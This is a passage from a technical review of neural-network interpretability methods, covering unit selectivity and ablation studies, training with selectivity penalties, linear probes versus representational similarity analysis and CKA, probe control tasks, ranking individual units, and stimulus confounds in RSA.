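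Lado and Dobs also ranked the kernels in the last convolutional layer by the effect of silencing each one. The Face Selectivity Index correlated most strongly with this ranking, but only at −0.29. (The correlation is presumably negative because the most important kernel has rank 1.) The other three criteria produced rankings that were similar to each other but different from both the index ranking and the silencing ranking.

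The four criteria gave quite different counts of face-preferring units, but the choice of criterion made little difference to decoding. Lado and Dobs took 96 kernels chosen by each criterion and trained a linear classifier to tell 100 people's faces apart, using ten photographs of each person. Accuracy was very similar for all four sets. Lado and Dobs report no comparison with randomly chosen kernels, so this may mean that each criterion finds useful kernels or that almost any 96 would do.

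### Ablation and overall accuracy

To test whether selective units matter causally, Morcos and colleagues ablated units by holding their activity at zero for every image. They did this in three kinds of image classifier: a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (1,000 classes).

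Morcos and colleagues first tested how much networks depend on individual units. They trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. As they ablated more and more units in random order, these networks lost accuracy on their training images after fewer ablations than networks trained on the true labels. They also compared 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, and the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

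They compared each unit's class selectivity with how much the network's error on test images rose when they ablated that unit. In the digit networks, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selective units were hardly more important than others. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less. Almost all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar when they replaced class selectivity with mutual information, which is also high for units with information about several classes.

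Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each unit's activity during training, makes networks more robust to ablation and their units less class-selective. They suggested that highly selective units might harm performance, and that methods for explaining a network through such units could be misleading.

### Ablation and individual classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran similar ablations but measured the damage to each class separately. Their main example is a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Ablating another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the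 waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

With 365 classes, the largest drop will look substantial for some units by chance alone, so these figures need a baseline. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the state space instead of units. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activity, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. The largest drop in any one class was generally smaller for random directions than for units. The units' axes therefore matter to this network, which a dissimilarity matrix could not have shown.

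Morcos et al. and Zhou et al. can both be right, because overall accuracy is an average over classes. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. If ablating a less selective unit lowers accuracy by one point in every class, the average falls by a full point, about 16 times as much. Zhou et al. found that, within the same network, ablating more selective units lowered overall accuracy less but lowered accuracy in the worst-affected class more. Their results therefore confirm the finding that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance, but they don't support the suggestion that selective units aren't worth studying.

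Selectivity also partly predicts which class loses the most accuracy when a unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this class from the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. It was right for 38% of the units in two networks it had not been trained on, which is far better than guessing. Martin's thesis, however, reports only a weak association between a unit's selectivity for a class and its importance for that class, and reports that the class for which a unit matters most is rarely the one for which it is most selective.

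Ablating a single unit may have little effect if other units do much the same job. Zhou and colleagues therefore ablated units in groups, each time adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Ablating five units lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and ablating ten lowered it by more than 40, while ablating random groups had a negligible effect. This shows that a few units can be crucial to a class, but not that choosing units by selectivity would find them, because they chose the units by their effect on accuracy. In another 2018 study, Amjad and colleagues ablated groups of units and found signs that selectivity is mildly beneficial, according to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020).

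Removing units can even improve accuracy on some classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports such gains when 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19, a larger image classifier, were removed. These gains can hide losses on other classes when accuracy is averaged over all classes.

### Training with more or less selectivity

Ablation tests a finished network whose other units learned to work alongside the missing one. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by controlling selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

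$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\overline{SI},$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each hidden layer and then over layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it.

Leavitt and Morcos's main network was ResNet18, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Without the extra term, its average selectivity was 0.35 and its test accuracy was 51.6%. With $\alpha=-1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, about a third of the normal level, accuracy matched the ordinary network's, and it declined only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity about twentyfold and lost roughly 2 points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried, and in ResNet18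 accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha=5$.

A network could lower the penalty just by rotating its activity. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. They compared the penalised networks with ordinary ones using canonical correlation analysis, a similarity measure that ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes, and found that the representations differed by more than such changes could explain. They also searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest class selectivity. In most layers, the highest selectivity they could find fell as the penalty grew stronger, but in the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed. Near the output, some directions in the network's activity therefore stayed selective for class even though single units had become less selective.

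Because the penalty changed more than the choice of axes, the gain in accuracy may come from the change in geometry rather than from the lower selectivity itself. The experiment still shows that these networks can classify images just as well with far less selectivity than they normally develop. However, it tested only selectivity for whole classes, and units tuned to simpler features, such as edges, may matter more.

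Training reliably produces selective units, which is puzzling if they are mostly unnecessary. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked ResNet-50 networks as they trained on the full ImageNet. Class selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell over the next few passes in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Ablating the most selective units in the early and intermediate layers did more damage in the first few passes than later, though always less than ablating random units. In the last group, ablating selective units did more damage than ablating random ones throughout training.

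Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and intermediate layers. Accuracy fell significantly when they applied the penalty from the start of training, but not when they introduced it after five epochs. They conclude that most selective units in these layers are left over from early training, when they helped the network learn. They suggest that later layers initially rely on crude class signals from earlier ones, since the CKA similarity between early and late layers is high at first and then falls. The harm from an early penalty seems to conflict with the results of Leavitt and Morcos, who penalised selectivity throughout training and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by about 1 point. The two studies used different datasets and penalised different layers, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

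### Selective units in language models

Since 2025, researchers have run many similar experiments on language models, usually ablating groups of units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) gives fairly clear evidence that units selected by their responses can affect performance. In seven models, ablating the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy on grammaticality judgements by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. But ablation effects were not larger for phenomena that engaged the same units more consistently across sentences.

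The effect of setting units to zero can depend on where they are in the model. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) zeroed grammar-related units in different parts of language models and compared the damage with that from zeroing random units. In models that had not been primed with another language, later layers could make up for damage to early ones.

The method of choosing units can also change whether a language appears to have its own units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to Chinese or English in 17 language models. It ranked units either by activity alone or by activity multiplied by the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in that activity. With the gradient included, ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but for the English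 units the difference between the two languages was indistinguishable from zero in 12 of them. With activity alone, which the study tried on nine models, ablating a language's units hurt that language significantly more than the other in seven models for each language.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) chose the units for each task by their estimated effects on the output rather than by their responses. It then ablated them and compared the damage to other tasks in the same domain with the damage to tasks in other domains. The units with the largest effects need not be the most active ones. In the late layers of an image transformer, for example, the most active components increasingly differ from those that drive the classification. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that some of the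 most active components there work against the classification.

Researchers also disagree about what value should replace a unit's activity. Morcos and colleagues used zero partly because, in their CIFAR-10 networks, setting a unit to its average activity did more damage. In language models, some units are normally extremely active, so setting them to zero can disrupt the whole model whatever those units represent. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that this could explain why zeroing a supposed "language network" impaired performance in an earlier study. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* avoids the problem by replacing each unit's activity with its value from an alternative run of the model.

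Redundancy can make a unit look unimportant even when the network uses the feature it responds to. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), one unit distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words, but ablating it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to the many other units that carry the same distinction, and recommends removing the feature's direction from the state space instead, which affects all of these units at once.

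### Place-like units in networks that recognise objects

Some cells in and around the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, fire when an animal is in a particular place, faces a particular direction or is close to a wall. Neuroscientists often take this tuning as a sign that the cells support navigation. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for the same kinds of tuning in networks trained only to recognise objects.

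They built a virtual room and rendered the view in 24 directions from each of 289 locations. They then passed these images through several networks, mainly VGG-16, and trained linear regressions to predict location, direction and distance to the nearest wall from a layer's activity. Regressions trained on 30% of the locations predicted all three for the remaining locations much better than chance, even when the networks were untrained and had random weights.

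Many units in VGG-16 met criteria that neuroscientists have used for place, head-direction or border cells, and most had mixed selectivity, often for both place and direction. Luo and colleagues ranked the units by how strongly they showed each kind of tuning, excluded the highest-ranked, and trained new regressions on the rest. Excluding even a large share of the most place-like units barely changed the error in predicting location, and excluding as many random units had a similar effect. The error rose more when they excluded the units with the largest weights in the original regression, but they could still decode location after excluding many of these.

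Unlike in the ablations described earlier, where the rest of the network stayed fixed, the new regression could adjust its weights to use whatever information remained. The result therefore shows that information about location is spread over many units and is easy to decode without the most place-like ones, but not whether a system that navigates would depend on those place-like units.

In comments published by eLife, a reviewer of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* made a similar objection and proposed having a network perform a navigation task, then ablating its tuned units. The reviewer also thought that the criteria for place cells were looser than those in many animal studies, and noted that few of the network's units were tuned to place but not direction, unlike cells in the hippocampus. Another reviewer worried that the results might depend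 on the visual details of the one virtual room. Luo and colleagues replied that they intended the networks as a baseline that researchers should rule out before concluding that a type of cell has a special role in navigation, not as a model of the brain.

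## What linear probes find that distances can hide

A linear probe is trained to decode a single feature, so its weights can ignore variance unrelated to that feature, whereas a Euclidean distance includes all the variance. A feature may therefore be easy to decode (the third meaning of "prioritises") even if its share of the variance (the second meaning) is too small to affect the distances much.

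### Fitting a probe

One common probe is ridge regression. For a feature with two values, the analyst codes them as +1 and −1 in a vector $z$ with one entry per stimulus, subtracts each unit's mean from the activity table $X$, and looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac1n\lVert z-Xw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the average squared error over the $n$ stimuli. The second penalises large weights, which helps to prevent the probe from fitting accidents of a small sample. The solution is

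$$w=(C+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\frac1n X^{\top}z,\qquad C=\frac1n X^{\top}X .$$

Each entry of the vector $X^{\top}z/n$ is one unit's covariance with the feature, so it depends only on that unit's tuning. Multiplying by $(C+\lambda I)^{-1}$ corrects for the way units vary together and reduces the weight on directions in which activity varies a lot. The analyst usually tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that predicts best on stimuli left out of the fit. Ideally, the analyst then measures the final accuracy on a third set of stimuli, because choosing $\lambda$ by its accuracy on the second set makes that accuracy slightly too high.

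### A feature with 1% of the variance

Suppose a feature with two equally common values moves the average pattern by $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ along one direction, and that the activity also has Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ along that direction and independent of the noise in other directions. The best linear probe then has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

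where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $x$ standard deviations above its mean. The total variance of the layer does not appear in this formula.

For example, a layer of 100 units might encode two independent features, $a$ and $b$, along two directions at right angles. Feature $a$ moves the activity pattern by ±9.11 (a variance of 83), and feature $b$ moves it by ±1 (a variance of 1). Each unit also has noise with a variance of 0.16, which adds 16 across the layer and brings the total variance to 100.

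| | Share of variance | Squared distance from changing it alone | Best probe accuracy | RSA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature a | 83% | 332 | over 99.99% | 0.9999 |
| Feature b | 1% | 4 | 99.4% | 0.01 |
| Noise | 16% | | | |

The last column gives the correlation between each feature's model matrix and the average squared distances in a large, balanced set of stimuli. A probe decodes $b$ incorrectly only about six times in a thousand, even though an analyst who saw $b$'s correlation of 0.01 would probably conclude that the layer ignores it. The noise has 16 times the variance of $b$, but it is spread over 100 directions, and only the noise along $b$'s direction can cause errors. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the probe's accuracy is $\Phi(2.5)$.

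If all of the noise lay along $b$'s direction instead, its standard deviation there would be 4 and the best accuracy would fall to 60%, but the three shares of variance would stay the same. A feature's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to how easy it is to decode unless the analyst also knows which directions the noise lies in.

### Similarity scores as averages over readouts

Distances and readouts are still closely related. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) showed that several similarity scores, including CKA, measure how well linear readouts from two layers agree on average.

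Their argument starts with a single decoding task, which is a target value $z_i$ for each stimulus. They find the best weights for reading this target from layer $X$ and from layer $Y$, then take the inner product of the two readouts' outputs over all stimuli. "Best" means that the output matches the target as closely as possible, minus a penalty. If the penalty applies only to the size of the weights, the best weights for $X$ are proportional to $X^{\top}z$ and the outputs to $XX^{\top}z$. The agreement between the two layers is then proportional to

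$$z^{\top}XX^{\top}YY^{\top}z .$$

Harvey and colleagues average this over random tasks in which the targets for different stimuli are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The average is $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$, the numerator of CKA. Dividing it by $\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F$, which normalizes it as in a correlation, gives CKA.

Such an average can hide a feature completely. Take the layer from the example without its noise, and compare it with a second layer that encodes $a$ in the same way but does not encode $b$ at all. Because the penalty keeps weights small, the strength of a readout is proportional to the variance of the feature it reads, so the readout for $a$ is 83 times as strong as the one for $b$. The score is

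$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{83^2}{83\sqrt{83^2+1^2}}=0.9999 .$$

The two layers look almost identical under CKA, although no probe could decode $b$ from the second one. CKA uses squares of variances, so a feature with a small share of the variance has an even smaller effect on the score.

Changing the penalty changes how much each feature counts. If the penalty applies to the variance of the readout's output instead of the size of its weights, the same average gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis, in which every direction of the activity counts equally. This score is 0.71 for the two noiseless layers, which clearly shows that something is missing. But in a real layer, directions that contain only noise count as much as the others.

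Harvey and colleagues also derive the agreement for the best and worst possible tasks. Once each unit's mean has been subtracted, a task with the same target for every stimulus always gives an agreement of zero, so the worst case can never be above zero and doesn't help find a missing feature. An analyst interested in $b$ can set $z$ to the values of $b$ and calculate the agreement for that task alone, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for testing specific hypotheses.

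Almudévar and Ortega (2026) ran a larger test in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, making 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers that they trained or collected. In the fully connected networks, they measured how much of one layer's variance could be reconstructed from another using only a rotation and a change of scale. This measure closely tracked CKA ($R^2$ = 0.937) and RSA ($R^2$ = 0.912). To test whether one network could use another's activity, they also trained a simple map between two layers and passed the result through the rest of the receiving network. Pairs of layers with very similar geometry almost always passed this test, but so did many pairs with quite different geometry.

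Almudévar and Ortega conclude that similar representations are sufficient, though not necessary, for similar function. Their proof requires that each layer can be reconstructed from the other without loss, and their experiments test the classes the networks had learned or groups of those classes. Neither the proof nor the experiments rule out the problem in the example, where CKA is 0.9999 even though a feature with little variance has been lost.

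### Decoding from networks before and after training

To find out which features a network keeps, an analyst needs stimuli whose features vary independently. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made two such sets of images for *What shapes feature representations?*. Their Trifeature set combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 images of each combination that differ in the shape's position and rotation. Each image in their Navon set, which is based on a 1977 perception experiment, shows a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

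Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one feature at a time. The validation images always included unseen values of the other features, such as new shapes in a colour task, so the networks had to generalise. They then froze each network and fitted linear classifiers to its upper layers, one for each feature. For each classifier, they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty and kept the most accurate.

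Hermann and Lampinen also fitted classifiers to untrained networks with random weights, and could decode all the features well above chance. In both architectures, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. For the Navon images, both shape and texture reached over 60% in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Accuracy fell in the fully connected layers that follow, but they had made these layers unusually narrow, with only 29 units each for Trifeature, and they leave open how much the width matters.

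Training made the target feature easier to decode wherever decoding accuracy was not already at its maximum. The other features generally became harder to decode than in the untrained network, but could still be decoded above chance. Above-chance decoding from a trained network therefore does not show that training created the information, and comparison with the untrained network may show that training removed some of it.

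In another experiment, two features predicted the correct answer equally well. When these were colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training, while shape was less decodable in some layers than before training. When they were shape and texture, shape was more decodable. The networks favoured whichever feature was easier to decode from random weights. When the second feature only partly predicted the answer, training generally made it less decodable or left it unchanged, and the effect was about the same size for most strengths of correlation. The second feature became slightly easier to decode only when it matched the target feature in 90% of images.

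Hermann and Lampinen compared the same kinds of network using RSA, with one minus the correlation between two patterns as the distance. Networks trained on the same task had much more similar geometry than networks trained on different tasks. Trained networks resembled untrained ones more than they resembled networks trained on another task. The average correlation between the dissimilarity matrices of two networks was 0.624 for shape-trained networks, 0.619 for untrained networks and 0.408 for texture-trained networks.

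After texture training, texture was highly decodable from every layer tested in both architectures, so these networks had all learned the feature they needed but arranged their activity differently. Two networks can therefore have a low RSA score even when both encode a feature, and networks with a high score may not share one. In a further experiment, a network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature had much the same geometry as one trained on the easy feature alone.

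### Probes and RSA on the same speech models

When the two methods disagree, the probe's answer can also be the less useful one. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) applied both methods to three speech models to find out where they encode phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Two of the models transcribed speech. One was a transformer, and the other was a recurrent network, which processes a recording step by step and carries information forward as it goes. The third model, also a recurrent network, matched spoken captions to pictures. Chrupała and colleagues analysed each model after training and with random weights.

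They used each method on two time scales. Locally, a linear probe predicted the phoneme at a single moment of the recording from the activity at that moment, and RSA tested whether moments with the same phoneme had similar activity. Globally, they pooled the activity over the whole utterance, using either a simple average or one with learned weights. The probe then predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in the utterance, and RSA tested whether utterances with similar phoneme sequences had similar pooled activity. They measured sequence similarity by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other.

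With pooled activity, both methods showed that training greatly strengthened the encoding of phonemes. With local activity, the probe showed only a small difference between the trained and random recurrent networks. Someone who had used only this local probe, the usual method for such models, would have concluded that training hardly mattered. Chrupała and colleagues suggest that a random recurrent network already helps the probe because it mixes the current sound with those just before it. The random transformer mixes all moments of the recording together, and its deeper layers gave the probe no such advantage.

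Local RSA gave low correlations for both trained and random models, perhaps partly because few pairs of moments share a phoneme. Suppose pairs with the same phoneme are more similar than other pairs by one standard deviation. If half of all pairs matched, the correlation would be 0.45. With 40 equally common phonemes, only one pair in 40 would match and the correlation would be 0.15, even though the activity would separate phonemes just as well.

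The RSA results for the model that matched captions to pictures needed another check, because captions with similar wording tend to describe similar pictures. Activity could therefore appear to follow phonemes when it followed the images. Chrupała and colleagues controlled for visual similarity and found that activity in the top recurrent layers still helped considerably to predict phoneme similarity. They recommend always including a randomly initialised model and using more than one method. Their comparison of RSA with probes is not perfectly matched, since global RSA takes the order of the phonemes into account, unlike the global probe.

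### Counting shape units and reading out shape

The number of units that encode a feature need not predict how well that feature can be decoded either. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, measured both in networks that classify photographs. They redrew each photograph in five artificial textures, so that two versions of one photograph share a shape but not a texture, and different photographs in the same texture share a texture but not a shape.

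Across many pairs of images, Islam and colleagues correlated each unit's response to one image with its response to the other. A high correlation for pairs with the same shape suggests that the unit encodes shape. They added up the correlations for each feature and used a formula to divide the layer's units among shape, texture and everything else. The resulting counts are estimates for the whole layer and depend on a baseline that the researchers choose.

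To measure how well the object's outline could be decoded, they froze the network and trained a small readout on its last layer to label each point of the image as object or background. A second readout also had to name the category of object at each point. The readouts in the table below had three layers, so they were not linear probes. Each score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes and given as a percentage. All three networks are ResNet-50s with 2,048 units in the last layer. "Stylised" means redrawn in other textures.

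| Training images | Shape units | Texture units | Outline, photographs | Category, photographs | Outline, stylised | Category, stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 349 | 692 | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Stylised ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 376 | 640 | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |

Training on stylised images raised the number of shape units by more than half, but made the outlines of objects in ordinary photographs slightly harder to decode. The extra shape units helped only on stylised images, where texture gives no clue to the object. Which network encodes shape "better" therefore depends on whether the analyst counts shape units or decodes shape, and on the images used for decoding.

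A three-layer readout scored 58.0 for outlines on a ResNet-50 with random weights, so much of the trained network's score of 79.8 did not come from training. For categories, the random network scored only 6.0. Islam and colleagues also report a surprising amount of outline information in the trained network's early layers. But a linear, one-layer readout scored only 44.7 on the first stage, less than the 48.0 it scored on the last stage of a random network. It scored 52.7 and 59.6 on the second and third stages, so the evidence for them is somewhat stronger.

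Islam and colleagues next tested whether the readouts relied on the units with the matching label. When they trained readouts on only the highest-ranked shape or texture units, texture units gave better results in the ImageNet network and shape units gave better results in the stylised one. The results were less clear when they removed units from a finished readout. In the ImageNet network, removing 300 shape units lowered the outline score from 70.6 to 61.6, but removing 300 units from the "everything else" group lowered it almost as much, to 62.9. In the stylised network, removing 300 texture units lowered the outline score from 76.4 to 55.0, while removing 300 shape units lowered it only to 58.6. For categories, removing shape units did more damage than removing texture units.

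They conclude that the stylised network depends more on its shape units because its scores fell further when they removed those units. However, the starting scores match those of a one-layer readout for the ImageNet network and a three-layer readout for the stylised one. The deeper readout may have been more sensitive to missing units, so the difference between the networks is weak evidence for their conclusion. All of these tests also measure what a readout uses, not what the network uses to classify a photograph.

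### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this and applied it to ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word has. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

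Hewitt and Liang define a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This is a property of a probe on a particular layer and is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of only 4.5 points. The more powerful probe was barely more accurate on the real task but could memorise far more. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised the difference to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common regularisation method that randomly silences units during training, did not help.

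The control task also changed a comparison between layers:

| Layer | Real task | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, where it did hardly better than on an untrained network. But it was also worse at recognising individual words in the second layer, so its part-of-speech predictions there probably relied less on memorised words and more on information about grammar.

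Researchers have objected to this method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the control task ranked probes wrongly. The paper's new probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, so it would be the least selective of the probes compared by this measure, but other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with random tags. A layer that keeps words easy to tell apart does help, so the control score depends on the layer as well as the probe.

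Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies the same random tags to part-of-speech probes. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treats a large difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That goes too far if it means that the model learned the property. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network had a difference of 20.6, so an analyst needs an untrained baseline as well as the control task.

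A control is more useful when it targets the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes on two language models. The probes predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, so position still helps predict the label, but the labels no longer track which states at that position succeeded.

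All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the true labels than on the shuffled ones. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The average advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes therefore detected more than position, but this does not show that the models use the same information when they answer.

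### Ranking units by probe weights

Researchers also use probes to find individual units, assuming that the units with the largest weights matter most for the feature. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) introduced a supervised method for doing this in language models. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used it to argue that some word classes, such as interjections, are localised in a few units while others are spread over many. Its probe penalised both the absolute and squared sizes of the weights. The penalty on absolute sizes favours solutions with few units, so the number of units that seem to encode a word class depends partly on the penalty.

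A probe's weights can be a misleading guide to which units encode a feature, even when the probe reads that feature perfectly. Suppose unit 1 responds as $b+m$ and unit 2 as $m$, where $m$ is an unrelated feature. Weights of 1 and −1 read $b$ exactly, so the two units rank equally by weight magnitude. But unit 2 carries no information about $b$, and the probe uses it only to cancel $m$. Weights also depend on the range of a unit's activity. To read $b$ from a unit that responds as $0.1b$, a probe needs a weight of 10, unless the analyst has first rescaled the units.

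*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) tests three ways of ranking units. The first uses the weights of a linear probe. The second uses a probe that assumes Gaussian activity and adds the most informative remaining unit at each step. The third uses no probe and ranks each unit by the difference between its average responses to different values of the feature. It would correctly give unit 2 in the two-unit example a score of zero. The paper applies all three methods to multilingual BERT, whose layers have 768 units, for grammatical features such as tense and gender in nine languages. With three layers, this gives 156 combinations of language, feature and layer.

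Earlier studies judged a ranking by how well the probe that produced it performed on the top units. Antverg and Belinkov separated the quality of the probe from that of the ranking by giving each probe the rankings from every method, as well as random and reversed rankings. In about half of the 156 combinations, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with the units it ranked highest. High accuracy on the top units may thus be due to a good probe rather than a good ranking. The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate, but control tasks showed that it also memorised more.

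They then intervened on the model to find out which units it used. Setting units to zero had surprisingly little effect. In most cases, they could silence about 400 units in layer 2 without changing the model's predictions. They had more effect when they shifted the top-ranked units towards their average activity for another value of the feature, for example from masculine to feminine. They counted a shift as successful if the model then predicted the same word with a different value of that feature, such as "made" instead of "makes" for tense.

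For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 units ranked highest by the difference in averages succeeded for 37% of words. Another 12% changed in some other way, so the units were not specific to gender. Setting the same 50 units to zero never had the intended effect. In most cases, this ranking, which uses no probe, changed more words successfully and with fewer units than either probe-based ranking. It did so even though probes usually decoded the features less accurately from the units it chose. For Spanish number in layer 12, it reached a success rate of 40% with 80 units, compared with 23% with 150 units for the linear probe's ranking and 16% with 140 for the Gaussian probe's. The linear probe's ranking did better for English tense in the same layer (51% against 46%), but needed twice as many units. In another multilingual model, XLM-R, the two rankings did about equally well.

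## Choosing stimuli, distances and unit weights for a similarity analysis

A probe's result depends on its penalty, capacity and labels. Basic RSA fits no parameters, but the analyst still has to choose the stimuli, the distance measure, the scale of each unit, and whether to adjust the layer's features to match the target. Any of these choices can change which feature seems to matter most in a layer, even though the network stays the same.

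### Stimuli whose features vary together

If all the red stimuli are circles and all the blue ones are squares, the model matrices for colour and shape are identical, so a layer's RSA score is the same for both features. Weaker associations also make the matrices correlate. Suppose colour and shape each have two equally common values, coded as +1 and −1, and correlate at $r$ across stimuli. Two stimuli share a colour if the product of their colour codes is +1, and likewise for shape. In a large stimulus set these products correlate at $r^2$, and so do the two model matrices. If colour predicts shape for 95% of the stimuli, $r$ is 0.9, and a layer that encodes only colour will score 0.81 for shape.

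Features with many values cause the same problem when stimuli that are similar in one feature tend to be similar in the other. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this a second-order confound in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). Their simplest simulation uses 100 stimuli, which are points in a plane grouped into two clusters. One system's similarities depend only on the distance between two points, and the other's only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. With cluster centres at (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are far apart and lie in directions about 76° apart, so the two systems' similarity matrices are highly correlated. With centres at (1, 1) and (8, 8), the clusters are just as far apart but lie in the same direction, and the correlation is low. They call the false match in the first case a mimic effect,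 and the dependence of the score on the stimuli a modulation effect.

They produced both effects in VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One network learned from ordinary images, and another from images in which the position of a single altered pixel indicated the class. They used a search to choose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them closely matched the ordinary network's distances between classes (rank correlation above 0.9). The second network classified images perfectly with the pixel and at chance without it, while the pixel did not affect the ordinary network. The two networks' outputs therefore depended on entirely different features. Yet on images with the pixel, their RSA score was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not match the class distances, and it was low for every pixel-trained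 network on images without the pixel.

The same manipulation also works with brain data. Dujmović and colleagues arranged small patches in 3,200 images from eight categories to follow the distances in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the macaque data as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers trained the patch networks from scratch, so features left over from earlier training can't explain the match.

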